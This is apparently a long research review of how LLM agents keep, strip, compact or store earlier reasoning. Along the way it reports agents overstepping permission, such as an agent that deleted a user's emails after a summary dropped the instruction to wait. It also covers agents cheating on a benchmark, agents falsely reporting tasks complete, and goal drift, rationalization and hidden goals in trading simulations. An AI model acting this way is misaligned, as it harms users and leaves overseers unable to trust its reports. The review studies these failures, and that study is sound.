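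In every benchmark here except Tau², the agent normally works from a single request, so removing earlier reasoning must have meant removing it within a turn. MiniMax's figures provide strong evidence against removing all reasoning between steps, but little evidence about whether to keep it after the user sends another message.

OpenAI found that SWE-bench scores improved by about 3% when the developer sent the model's reasoning back along with tool results. Coffey and Mital report that GPT-5 scored 5% better on TAUBench, the predecessor of Tau², with the interface that keeps reasoning between steps than with the one that drops it. OpenAI does not specify whether these figures are percentage points or relative gains, or how much the scores vary from run to run.

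*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* found that keeping earlier reasoning raised Qwen3 models' scores by about 2% to 5% on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a test of tool use. Changing only the random seed could shift a score by up to about 3%, which is as large as some of these gains, so each reported figure is an average of three runs. The layout of the history had a larger effect. Scores were 6% to 8% higher when the model received the history as a series of messages than when it received the same material as one block of text.

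Layout also matters in conversation. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, had two models negotiate prices, ask for donations, give emotional support and pursue social goals. In one version, the model made each remark through a tool call and received the other person's reply as the tool's result, so its reasoning stayed in the context. Both models did better with this version in all four settings than in an ordinary conversation that dropped old reasoning. But for Qwen3.8-Flash, the tool version also beat an ordinary conversation that kept the reasoning, so keeping the reasoning cannot explain the whole gain.

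### Eight models, one deletion

Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether to keep a model's reasoning after a turn ends in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*. They ran eight open models on BFCL sessions of two to eight turns. In one condition, the model kept its reasoning from every turn. In the other, they removed the reasoning from earlier turns but kept the model's actions, their results and its reasoning in the current turn. Each model ran every task three times per condition, and an automatic checker scored each outcome without being given the condition.

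| Model | Success with reasoning kept | Success with earlier turns' reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8% | 0.5% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2% | 2.7% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1% | 27.8% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4% | 37.4% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9% | 4.9% |

The number in most of the names is the model's size in billions of parameters. Size did not predict the effect. Of the three 32B models, one lost 51.3 points, one lost 1.3 and one gained 0.2. Removing earlier reasoning clearly hurt two models and slightly helped two, and for the other four the difference was within the margin of error.

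Missing information is unlikely to explain a collapse as complete as Baichuan's, because all its earlier actions and their results were still in the context. In one task, Baichuan made four calls and reached the right result when its reasoning was kept, but when the reasoning was removed, it made one call to change folders and stopped. Li and colleagues interpret such failures as a loss of continuity. A related possibility is that Baichuan had rarely processed histories with the reasoning removed and could not continue them.

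Other models kept going but repeated themselves. When Li and colleagues removed only the reasoning from the first 40% of turns, the share of R1-Distill-14B's sessions with a repeated identical call rose from 17% to 66%. In one session, the model listed the same folder 418 times. Qwen3-8B completed one task in 6 calls with its reasoning and in 410 without it. Both attempts count as successes, so a success rate alone would not show the difference.

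Qwen3's chat template may explain why the near-zero results for the Qwen3 models conflict with the gains of 2% to 5% on the same benchmark. A chat template is the program that turns a conversation into the text a model receives. According to Mouseli and Moayedi, Qwen3's template deletes reasoning from earlier turns by default. Li and colleagues passed every request through each model's official template. Unless they overrode that default, the Qwen3 models received almost the same text in both conditions, and the differences between the two conditions are mostly noise. That would also explain why Qwen3-32B's success rate stayed between 53% and 56.5% no matter how much of its earlier reasoning they deleted.

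### The Claude Code bug

In March and April 2026, Anthropic accidentally removed old reasoning from real users' sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code normally keeps earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company released a change on 26 March to make it cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour of inactivity, when the cached text has expired and the server has to process the whole history again. Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once, when the session resumed, and then go back to keeping everything.

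Because of a bug, Claude Code cleared the agent's earlier reasoning again on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. A message sent while the agent was using a tool started a new turn, so the agent also lost its reasoning about the work in progress. People using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 complained that the agent was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Every request also missed the cache because the history had changed, which Anthropic believes made some users reach their usage limits sooner. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

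The episode had no control group, and Anthropic published no success rates for the affected sessions. From 4 March to 7 April, Claude Code also had a lower default setting for how much the models think, which may have caused some of the complaints from the first 12 days of the bug. The problem was hard to detect. The change passed code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause, partly because the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle.

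The complaints make sense because a record of actions leaves out the agent's plans and the options it rejected without trying. Suppose the sales agent switches off the nightly email report to managers so that they don't receive its test reports, and plans in its reasoning to switch the email back on afterwards. If the program deletes the reasoning, the command remains in the history, but nothing shows that the change was meant to be temporary. The agent may finish the job with the email still off, or it may notice the setting, mistake it for another fault and spend several steps investigating its own work. It may also go through all the rejected options again.

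Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, tested when losing earlier reasoning matters. They stopped an agent partway through its work, deleted some of its reasoning and let it continue. The agent scored 0.872 on a set of rules for the task with all of its reasoning, and the same with only the latest piece. The score fell to 0.760 when they deleted only the latest piece and to 0.675 when they deleted everything. In another test, clearing the reasoning after the agent had written the relevant code to disk made no difference.

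Wang and colleagues conclude that old reasoning matters most while it is the only record of a plan or an intermediate result. By that rule, stripping would have the wrong effect on both of the sales agent's thoughts. It would delete the plan to switch the email back on, which exists only in the reasoning, while the exchange-rate theory would survive in the edited file and its comment.

### Agents and chatbots that did better without it

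Wang and colleagues also report one of the largest gains from removing reasoning. On 80 tasks in coding, office work, security and web use, DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 62.7 with all of its earlier reasoning and 71.8 when the program deleted each piece of reasoning after its step ended. Deleting the reasoning also cut token use by 63%. A selective method, which used another model to find the most predictable 80% of passages in each piece of reasoning and deleted only those, scored 73.8.

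The true gain from deleting reasoning is probably smaller than the measured one, because the agent that kept all its reasoning may have scored low by chance on these 80 tasks. Deleting a random 5% of the reasoning tokens raised the average by 5.3 points, a lot for such a small cut, and every other method of deletion raised it too.

On all 260 tasks, the selective method scored 71.8, compared with 69.9 for full reasoning. It did worse in three of the four areas, and its average was higher only because it scored 70.7 on security, where full reasoning scored 47.8. On the 200 tasks outside security, the selective method scored 72.1 and full reasoning scored 76.5.

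*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* concerns a model's visible replies. Besides the split arithmetic problems described earlier, it used real conversations between people and chatbots. Four models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answered later messages with either the full history or a reduced one, and GPT-5 judged which answer was better. Deleting the chatbot's past replies but keeping the user's messages lowered answer quality modestly, and the answers stayed on topic about as well as before. Replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary often produced better answers than the full history did. Answer quality fell seriously only when the user's earlier messages were deleted too.

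The study also used a judge model to look for errors or habits carried over from earlier replies, and it found them in 104 of 729 responses by GPT-5.2, or 14%. Most often, GPT-5.2 stuck to an earlier approach after the user had asked for something different. In one conversation, the user asked for code to plot data with one method and then asked to switch to another, but GPT-5.2 kept a setting that suited only the first.

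The researchers then replaced the old replies with unrelated text of the same length in 96 of these cases, and the judge no longer found the problem in any of them. They take this as evidence that the content of the replies causes the harm, rather than their length. This result was almost certain, though, because unrelated text contains no earlier claim or approach for the model to carry over.

Chatbots can probably do without their past replies more easily than agents can do without their earlier reasoning. In the conversations studied, 36% of later messages made sense on their own, and the user's messages contained much of what the model needed. An agent may work through a hundred steps after a single message, and most of those steps depend on earlier ones. The main tests used conversation histories from public datasets, so the past replies usually came from a different chatbot than the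 one being tested, although a follow-up with each model's own replies gave similar results.

### How an average can hide a reversal

A benchmark score combines runs that went well from the start with runs that contained an early mistake. Keeping reasoning could help in the first group and harm in the second, and the score would show only the balance. Pakhomov and colleagues found a reversal of this kind when they edited something other than reasoning. They stopped agents in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, just after an agent had changed a database. They set the message that the agent received to report either success or failure, and separately kept or undid the change itself. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then continued the task from that point:

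| State of the database | Tasks completed after a message of success | Tasks completed after a message of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change present | 49% | 38% |
| Change undone | 28% | 45% |

A message reporting success raised the completion rate by 11 points when it was true and lowered it by 17 when it was false. The average of these two effects is a loss of only 3 points, which on its own would make the message seem to hardly matter.

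The published comparisons of retained and stripped reasoning are also biased towards the policy a model was trained under. MiniMax built M2 to work with its earlier reasoning in place, so removing that reasoning probably gives the model a kind of history that was rare in its training. To separate the value of the reasoning from the effect of training, a developer would have to train two copies of one model, one under each policy, and test each copy under both. The developers that reported figures also sell retention as a feature, and they have not published the individual runs that others would need to look for early errors.

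### An experiment that would isolate early errors

A suitable experiment would independently vary whether the agent keeps its earlier reasoning and whether that reasoning contains an early error. Researchers would save an agent's state soon after it reached a conclusion, including its files and everything else it had changed. They would choose some states where the conclusion was right and others where the agent had made a mistake by itself and reached a wrong conclusion. From each state, they would run the agent many times with its reasoning kept and many times with it removed.

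Starting both versions from the same state matters because early errors are more common on hard tasks. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) also uses paired runs, comparing agents that receive help with agents that continue from the same point without it, because an overall success rate cannot show which runs the help rescued and which it harmed.

For states that contain an error, the main outcome would be the recovery rate. The other states have no mistake to correct, so the comparison across all four conditions would use task success, S:

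I = (S_kept,sound − S_stripped,sound) − (S_kept,error − S_stripped,error)

If I is zero, keeping reasoning has the same effect in both kinds of run. If I is positive, keeping it is less beneficial after an early error and may be harmful.

The numbers in the next table are invented. In this example, 20% of runs contain an early error, 20 steps remain, and a run that corrects its error then succeeds as often as one that never had it. If the recovery rate is r per step, the chance of success after an early error is [1 − (1 − r)^20] times the success rate of runs without one.

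| Invented example | Recovery rate per step | Success without an early error | Success after an early error | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning kept | 0.02 | 85% | 28.3% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning stripped | 0.04 | 75% | 41.8% | 68.4% |

On a benchmark, keeping earlier reasoning would raise the average success rate by 5.3 points, similar to OpenAI's figure for TAUBench. But if an agent had made an early error, keeping its reasoning would lower its chance of success by 13.6 points. With these numbers, keeping reasoning is better on average as long as fewer than 42% of runs contain an early error.

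Shares close to that do occur on hard tasks. Pakhomov and colleagues took their saved planning grids from a larger collection of runs. In 393 of the 1,074 runs that the agent declared finished (37%), the grid held a wrong value that the agent had received confirmation it had set.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run the full experiment. Mouseli and Moayedi came closest with their file-moving agent. As described earlier, keeping notes that a later event had made wrong led Qwen3-8B to move more locked files. But keeping notes that still correctly recorded a file as locked cut the number of times the model tried to move it from 19 to 3 out of 75.

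This is the same reversal as in the invented table, but in a narrower setting. The notes were correct when the agent wrote them, the test covered a single decision, and the model wrote no new reasoning before acting. When the model did write new reasoning first, its notes made it respond more to such changes, so the reversal may disappear in agents that reason at every step.

Results from robots also suggest that a record of past failures can help. *LEAF* (2026) tested whether models that control robots, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, notice and correct their own failures. Agents that kept their history from failed attempts succeeded more often on later tries than agents that started afresh. The history included actions and results as well as reasoning, and the researchers reset the scene before each new try, so the robot did not have to undo any damage.

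Within a single attempt, the same agents were worse at using the available evidence. In 69% of the examined cases in which GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 wrongly reported that a task was complete, the agent's reasoning showed that it had noticed something odd and explained it away as normal.

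## Mistakes stored in summaries and memory

An agent that works for long enough fills its context window, however it handles old reasoning. The program running it then has to shorten the history, usually by compaction, in which a model writes a summary that replaces most or all of what came before. Some agents also save notes or records of finished runs and read them in later sessions. In both cases, the agent can keep a conclusion without the reasoning that produced it.

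### How compaction works

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied compaction in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. After each model output, OpenCode compares the number of tokens used with a limit, which most agents set at 90% to 95% of the context window. Some agents compact earlier because models reason less well over long inputs (*Context Compaction Theory*, 2026).

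When the context reaches the limit, the program prompts the model to summarize its work, including any "key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist". It then starts a fresh context with the standing instructions, the summary and an instruction to continue. The model no longer receives the rest of the history, including the user's original request. Some other agents also keep the most recent messages.

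By default, the model that did the work writes the summary. In the sales example, the model that blamed the exchange rate would write the summary from a history in which it had already acted on that theory.

Suppose the sales agent goes on to do other work on the report. At step 40 it lists the European orders for an unrelated reason, and two rows in the output have the same order number, which the agent doesn't notice. Then its context fills up:

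| | In the full history | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Currency conversion may be the cause | Cause: currency conversion (fixed) |
| Grounds | Nearly all of the excess is in European orders | Missing |
| Open question | Duplicate orders remain possible | Missing |
| Contrary evidence | Two rows with the same order number | Missing |

Stripping old reasoning would have removed the doubt but left the order list in the context, whereas compaction removes both and keeps the conclusion. With the full trace, the agent could still find the gap in its argument or the repeated order number.

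*KVMem* (2026) gives a general form of this argument. If Z(H) is the summary of a history H, and two histories H₁ and H₂ have the same summary, then

p_θ( · | Z(H₁) ) = p_θ( · | Z(H₂) )

If a run with duplicate orders and a run without them are both summarized as "Cause: currency conversion (fixed)", the model can't distinguish them from the summary and behaves the same way in both. The agent could list the orders again, but it has no reason to when the summary marks the problem as fixed.

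### What summaries leave out

Compaction often does little harm to benchmark scores. Salle and colleagues varied the limit from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, and the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with frequent compaction on PaperBench, where agents reproduce machine learning papers. It scored 0.38 at the lowest limit and about 0.60 at limits of 260,000 tokens or more.

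Salle and colleagues attribute the stable scores to the files that agents leave on disk and can reread after a compaction. Rereading would not help the sales agent much, because the file contains the agent's own misleading comment.

Removing the reasoning before the model wrote its summary lowered GPT-5.4's PaperBench score from 0.59 to 0.43 but made no clear difference to the other two models. Saving a copy of the full history to disk did not raise scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with it. One possible reason is that an agent has to suspect that information is missing before it looks for it in the saved copy. Each of these scores comes from only six runs, two on each of three papers.

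Summaries lost far more of the rules about how to do the work. In ProgramBench, agents rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating. These rules appear only in the first message. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth left out 1.93. Later summaries draw on earlier ones, so a lost rule rarely returns. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73, so part of the rise may come from a different mix of models in the runs with many compactions. Agents started cheating before the first compaction, so lost rules do not explain when the cheating began.

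The same pattern appeared in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries dropped 6% of the users' instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. After compaction, a message such as "continue" led it to delete emails without permission in 30 of the sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

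The number of violations fell to 13 when the user's next message repeated the instruction. Both conditions used the same summaries and inbox, so the missing instruction accounts for over half of the violations. The rest may come from how the summaries described the task. In one session, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam.

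On average, only 17% of the constraints the researchers inserted survived across the compaction methods tested. Retention reached about 90% for some histories of 10,000 tokens and declined as histories grew towards 100,000. Salle and colleagues suggest that models write summaries around what they need to continue. This would put both rules and doubts at risk, because an agent can carry on working without either.

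### How a guess becomes a fact

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested whether doubt is lost in mem0 and LangMem, two products that extract facts from conversations and store them for an agent's later use. Kwon gave them casual remarks, such as that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion to administrator. For all five wordings tested, both products stored a flat statement that Alice was an administrator. A store that kept each message verbatim preserved the original wording every time.

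Kwon then put different versions of the false claim into the prompt of an agent that decides on access requests. When the claim was a flat statement, each of the five models wrongly granted 81% of requests, a figure set by the mix of requests in the test. When the claim was that Alice was "probably" an administrator, two models granted none and the other three granted 24% to 40%. But four of the five models treated "reportedly" like a flat statement.

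If this carries over to an agent's own conclusions, the word "may" in the sales agent's diagnosis would matter to whoever reads it next. But Kwon's scenarios were artificial, and the claims came from users.

Both products updated the record if the same session later mentioned that Alice had lost her administrator role, and the agent then wrongly granted none of 16 requests. If the change happened outside that session, the old record stayed in place and the agent wrongly granted 11 or 12 of the 16, depending on the product. Summaries can therefore remove errors that somebody has corrected but tend to preserve undetected ones.

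Whether a summary keeps expressions of doubt also depends on how much the model has to compress. In *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), Kwon had Claude Haiku 4.5 reduce eight notes to 25 words in total. When a claim's doubt was written in brackets, the summaries kept the claim and its doubt 21% of the time, stated the claim as fact 28% of the time, and otherwise left it out. Under milder limits, the strongest model tested had kept every expression of doubt.

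Summaries can also introduce errors. In the labelled examples for *FACTWASH* (2026), a tool that checks new memories against their sources, 27 of 29 bad entries contained information that was not in the source.

People can remember a claim but confuse where it came from, for example whether they saw something or only heard about it. Psychologists call this source-monitoring failure, and *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) compares it to a similar weakness in agents that keep memories.

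An agent that records where a claim came from may leave out some of the evidence for it. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) examined stored memories that their cited passages did not fully support, and found the missing support elsewhere in the earlier history for nearly 60% of them. Once that history is gone, a sound conclusion with an incomplete citation looks the same as an unsupported one.

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes how an agent lost a fact by rewriting its notes. The user preferred a cosmetics brand called VelvetEssence, but the agent recorded it as a store. When asked about cosmetics, the agent named a rival brand that a neighbour liked, because the note about that brand was the only one containing the word "cosmetics". Later, an update deleted 86 notes and left five, and the agent confidently named another rival. An agent with a running summary lost the same fact but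 declined to answer, which is easier for a user to notice than a confident wrong answer.

A small calligraphy business reports a similar problem in *The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary* (2026). Its agents read their own session notes every time they started, which had grown to as much as 122 kilobytes per file. One agent gave the same outdated answer from its notes three times, and each time only checking the original source corrected it. The business ran no controlled test, so the case shows that agents can treat old notes as fact but not how often they do.

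### False beliefs in a game-playing agent's summary

The best-known case comes from *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model family. An independent developer, Joel Zhang, built an agent that used Gemini 2.5 Pro to play the video game Pokémon Blue. Every 100 steps (single actions in the game), the program replaced the record of the agent's recent actions with a summary, and every 1,000 steps it compressed the summaries again. The agent also kept a written list of goals.

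At one point in the game, the player has to give a thirsty guard a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants an item called Tea, which doesn't exist in the original. The agent treated the Tea as necessary and spent many hours looking for it. Google calls it "context poisoning" when false information about the game gets into the goals and the summary, and reports that it could take a very long time to undo. Agents in this state pursued impossible goals and repeated the same false statements.

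The account doesn't compare the agent with one that kept its full history, so it is unclear how much the summaries contributed. The Tea belief probably came from training data about the remakes, and the model could have produced it again even with an empty summary. In a second run, the developer told the model to disregard what it knew about the game. The model avoided several such errors, but the instruction may also have kept it from using helpful knowledge.

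The agent also tended to repeat past actions instead of making new plans when its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, though Google calls this observation anecdotal. Other evidence favours shorter histories. As described earlier, chatbots often answered better from one-sentence summaries of their past replies than from the full text. Salle and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report that clearing old tool results improved its agents' performance on an internal search test by 29%.

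The Pokémon agent had a reviewer, a second instance of Gemini that looked for mistakes every 25 turns. The reviewer worked from the same context as the agent, and Google lists it among the causes of the agent's fixations. An error can therefore pass between agents even when one of them is supposed to catch it.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that corrupted information can spread quickly through a shared memory because each agent trusts what it finds there. The closest measurements are of messages between agents, in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which examined agents that answered questions together, using three team designs and three benchmarks. Its method was generally better than earlier methods at identifying wrong answers because it estimated separately how correct and incorrect messages affect an agent. The method ranks answers by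 risk but does not count the extra errors that a bad message causes.

### Agents that imitate their past runs

Some agents store whole runs and look up similar ones when a new task arrives. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested three such agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. One answered questions about hospital records, one planned routes for a self-driving car, and one identified attacks on a network. Each started with 100 to 180 examples and followed one of four rules for adding its own runs:

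| Rule for adding runs | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add runs that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Add runs that pass a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The percentages are success rates. Storing everything made two of the agents worse than storing nothing, while strict selection more than doubled the success rate on hospital records. But strict selection requires the right answer, which an operator usually doesn't have.

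The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agents' new output resembled the old output, including its mistakes. To isolate the effect of those mistakes, Xiong and colleagues gave the driving agent the same retrieved examples but replaced its old outputs with correct ones. The agent did better from the start with these corrections. The gap widened over time when the agent stored every run or relied on a language model to approve runs for storage, but closed when it used the strict check.

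Deleting records that had led to poor results helped only when the check was reliable. Deletion raised success on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7% with the strict check, but lowered success from 60.7% to 53.1% with a language model as judge.

Agents can also store lessons drawn from their runs, such as "when European totals are too high, check the exchange rate". In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) compared storing lessons with storing raw runs on simulated household chores, online shopping and science tasks. Three models each went through ten rounds of practice and then attempted new tasks. On average, agents succeeded 53.5% of the time when they stored raw runs, 49.0% when they stored lessons and 49.3% when they stored both. All three averages were higher than the 40.6% for a basic agent without memory.

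The researchers also compared agents that discarded the guidance they wrote for each task with agents that kept it for later tasks. Keeping it lowered success rates in all four comparisons, by 3.3 to 28 percentage points. The largest drop was from 54.7% to 26.7%, for Llama-4-Scout on household chores. Some of the kept guidance may have been correct for its original task but wrong for later ones, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of false lessons alone.

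Wang, Panaganti and Zhou describe how a false lesson could return after somebody deletes it. If the sales agent follows its lesson about exchange rates, it edits the conversion file again, and the program stores that run. Deleting the lesson leaves the run in memory, so a model that later draws lessons from stored runs can reach the same one. The researchers found that suspect lessons were associated with later suspect lessons, which fits this account but does not prove that the earlier ones caused the later ones. Discarding guidance after each task does not fully prevent false lessons from returning either, because the runs it influenced remain in memory.

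## Whether stored reasoning carries goals forward

A stored lesson can bring back a false belief after somebody has deleted it. Stored reasoning might also bring back a goal, so that an agent keeps working towards something its user never asked for. This concern covers goal drift, rationalization and hidden goals, which need different kinds of evidence.

In goal drift, an agent's behaviour gradually departs from the goal its user or developer gave it. Suppose the sales agent starts by looking for the cause of the wrong totals. After forty steps of comparing the report with the payment records, it is adjusting figures to make the two match.

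A rationalization is an argument that makes a doubtful choice look acceptable, and an agent can reuse it for later choices. The sales agent might switch off a data check, reasoning that it is out of date, then switch off two more for the same reason without examining them.

A hidden goal is one the model pursues without disclosing it. In this case, the agent would intend from the start to make the totals match by any means, while telling the analyst that it was repairing the import. Drift and rationalization don't require concealment, since an agent may describe its new aim or its excuse to anyone who asks.

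### The deletion test

A goal can influence a later step through the model's weights or through text in its context. If the goal comes from the weights, the model will tend to arrive at it again after losing all its old reasoning. If the goal exists only in the reasoning trace, deleting the trace removes it. Let y be the behaviour in question, R the earlier reasoning and C the rest of the context. The contribution of the reasoning is

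T = P(y | C, R) − P(y | C)

Suppose an agent tampers with the sales figures in 60% of runs that continue with its old reasoning and in 55% of runs that continue without it. The reasoning adds only 5 percentage points, so something else causes most of the tampering. That could be the weights, but it could also be the instructions, the earlier actions and their results, which are all still in C.

Researchers can delete the old reasoning to test whether the behaviour depends on it. They can also give the reasoning to another model that would not otherwise show the behaviour, to test whether the text is enough to produce it.

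| | Another model adopts the behaviour | Another model does not |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour stops after deletion | The text carries the goal | The text matters, but only for some models |
| Behaviour returns after deletion | The text can carry the goal, but it also has another source | The source is the weights or the rest of the context |

Deleting an agent's earlier reasoning can also make it worse at tasks in general. Baichuan-M2-32B, for example, completed almost no tasks without it. Such an agent would misbehave less even if its goal had not changed, so a fair test has to measure ordinary task success as well. To detect concealment, researchers need to compare what the agent does with what it tells people.

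*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a small swap test on gpt-oss-20b. The model moved through a grid described in text, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a target square. The researchers took the prompt from one decision and added the start of the model's reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. They then forced the model to choose a move. On average, it gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the move that the transplanted reasoning had originally led to, and 13% to 17% to the move it had originally made on that prompt.

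The same weights can therefore produce a different decision when the reasoning changes. But the model had no history when it made each decision, and choosing a move in a grid is far simpler than pursuing a goal over many steps.

Okcu and colleagues also found that the model's decisions form before it states them. In 753 cases where the model explicitly announced a move in its trace, its preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. An operator who deletes only the sentence that states a goal could therefore leave the text that led to it.

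### Goal drift in a trading simulation

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured drift in an agent that managed investments for a fictional fund. Its instructions were either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no stock served both goals. In each simulated quarter, the agent received news and messages and then bought or sold stocks. A quarter usually took several tool calls, so it is closer to a turn than to a single pass through the loop.

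The main drift score compares the share of available money that the agent put into stocks matching its goal in the test and in an undisturbed run. If the agent invested 80% in those stocks when undisturbed and 60% in the test, its score is 0.2.

In one test, agents assigned either a profit goal or an emissions goal received emails and news articles over 30 quarters that contained arguments for the other goal but no instructions to switch. With the goal stated plainly in their instructions, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was emissions. Telling them to pursue only their assigned goal and ignore the other nearly eliminated the drift.

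A harder test used that stronger wording but gave the agent a temporary goal first. The agent had to maximize profit until the fund reached a certain size, then detect this unprompted and switch to minimizing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially when the first phase had lasted 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held to its goal after as many as 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens. Its drift score for purchases never rose above zero in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it was slightly slow to sell old holdings.

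The assigned goal stayed in the context throughout these runs, unlike the instructions that summaries left out in the compaction experiments. Arike and colleagues therefore looked for other causes by changing the text from the first phase. When they replaced that text with one token repeated to the same total length, nearly all the drift scores fell substantially, so a long context was not enough to cause the drift.

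They then kept the user's messages from the first phase but replaced the agent's replies, tool calls and results with random strings. Drift rose with the number of random replies, which suggests that the models were imitating the pattern of their past replies. The link between this effect and each model's usual drift was mostly too weak to rule out chance. An agent that imitates random strings also cannot trade, and the score counts that as drift even though the agent has adopted no other goal.

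The experiment also had each model continue a first phase written by the other. GPT-4o mini drifted less after Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first phase than after its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no drifting purchases after its own first phase but made some after GPT-4o mini's. Most of the individual differences could be due to chance, and Claude still drifted much less than GPT-4o mini whichever text they continued. The pattern suggests that both the text and the weights contributed to drift, and that the weights mattered more.

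At the end of each run in the hardest setting, the researchers asked the agent to state its goal. GPT-4o mini stated a goal that conflicted with its instructions in a large majority of runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. Models that drifted more also stated the wrong goal more often. An agent hiding a new aim would have had good reason to repeat the assigned goal, so these results are evidence of drift rather than concealment. The researchers also describe the drift they studied as unintentional.

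### Drift inherited from another agent

When they start from a clean history, newer models resist this kind of pressure much better than older ones. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading experiment with models including GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, testing the last two with and without thinking. Over 30 quarters of pressure to abandon profit for lower emissions, none of the newer models showed more than minor fluctuations.

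The researchers then had the newer models continue, for 10 more quarters, a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking adopted the drift and generally increased it. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically identified the right goal but had trouble carrying it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the right goal.

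All of these models had followed the assigned goal without the inherited history, so something in that history changed their behaviour. The GPT-5 models were not misled by the same history, so its influence also depends on a model's training. However, the test used a single drifted run, and another run might have misled different models.

The new agents also inherited GPT-4o-mini's investments. In a version with a temporary goal, several models put their new money into profitable stocks but kept the old low-emission ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions told the agent to reinvest its whole budget. It could also be a failure to undo the previous agent's investments. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the instructions explicitly included existing investments in that budget, so unclear instructions explain part of the measured drift.

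That version was harder for most models. GPT-4o-mini pursued lower emissions for 16 or 32 quarters, then continued for 10 more after it should have switched to profit. When other models took over after the longer run, only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated the drift within 10 quarters.

Another test comes closer to an agent reading its own stored reasoning. Each model spent 15 quarters maximizing profit, as instructed. The researchers then edited the instructions at the top of the conversation to require lower emissions. They didn't announce the change, and the same model continued with its full history. The GPT and Gemini models switched to cutting emissions at once. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (with thinking turned off) consistently kept pursuing profit.

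With thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched to the new goal. In one run it wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!", although its earlier trades had followed its instructions at the time. The history didn't show that the goal had changed, so the model mistook its correct past decisions for errors. Fresh reasoning kept it from continuing the old pattern, much as it made the file-moving agent in Mouseli and Moayedi's study more likely to act on a change.

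The effect of an inherited history also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages urged it to treat the sickest first. After taking over a drifted run, every newer model except Qwen3-235B recovered well. When the run also contained a change of goal, Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking also failed to recover fully. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is less likely to confuse a model than managing a portfolio. The models' own leanings about insurance and medical need may also have affected the results, since drift in this task meant putting the sickest patients first.

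The trading instructions required agents to reason aloud before each decision, so the inherited text contained reasoning as well as trades. However, in each test, agents inherited the whole history along with the investments. The results show that a history of pursuing one goal can steer some models away from another, but not how much of this effect comes from the reasoning.

### Justifications that outlast a decision

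In the trading runs that drifted, the agents often gave reasons for departing from their instructions. In one example from Menon and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini noted which stock had the highest expected growth, then bought a different one, citing environmental criticism and the need for a more sustainable approach. In another, Qwen3-235B took over from GPT-4o-mini and wrote of "our shift towards ethical and sustainable practices", as if this were the fund's policy.

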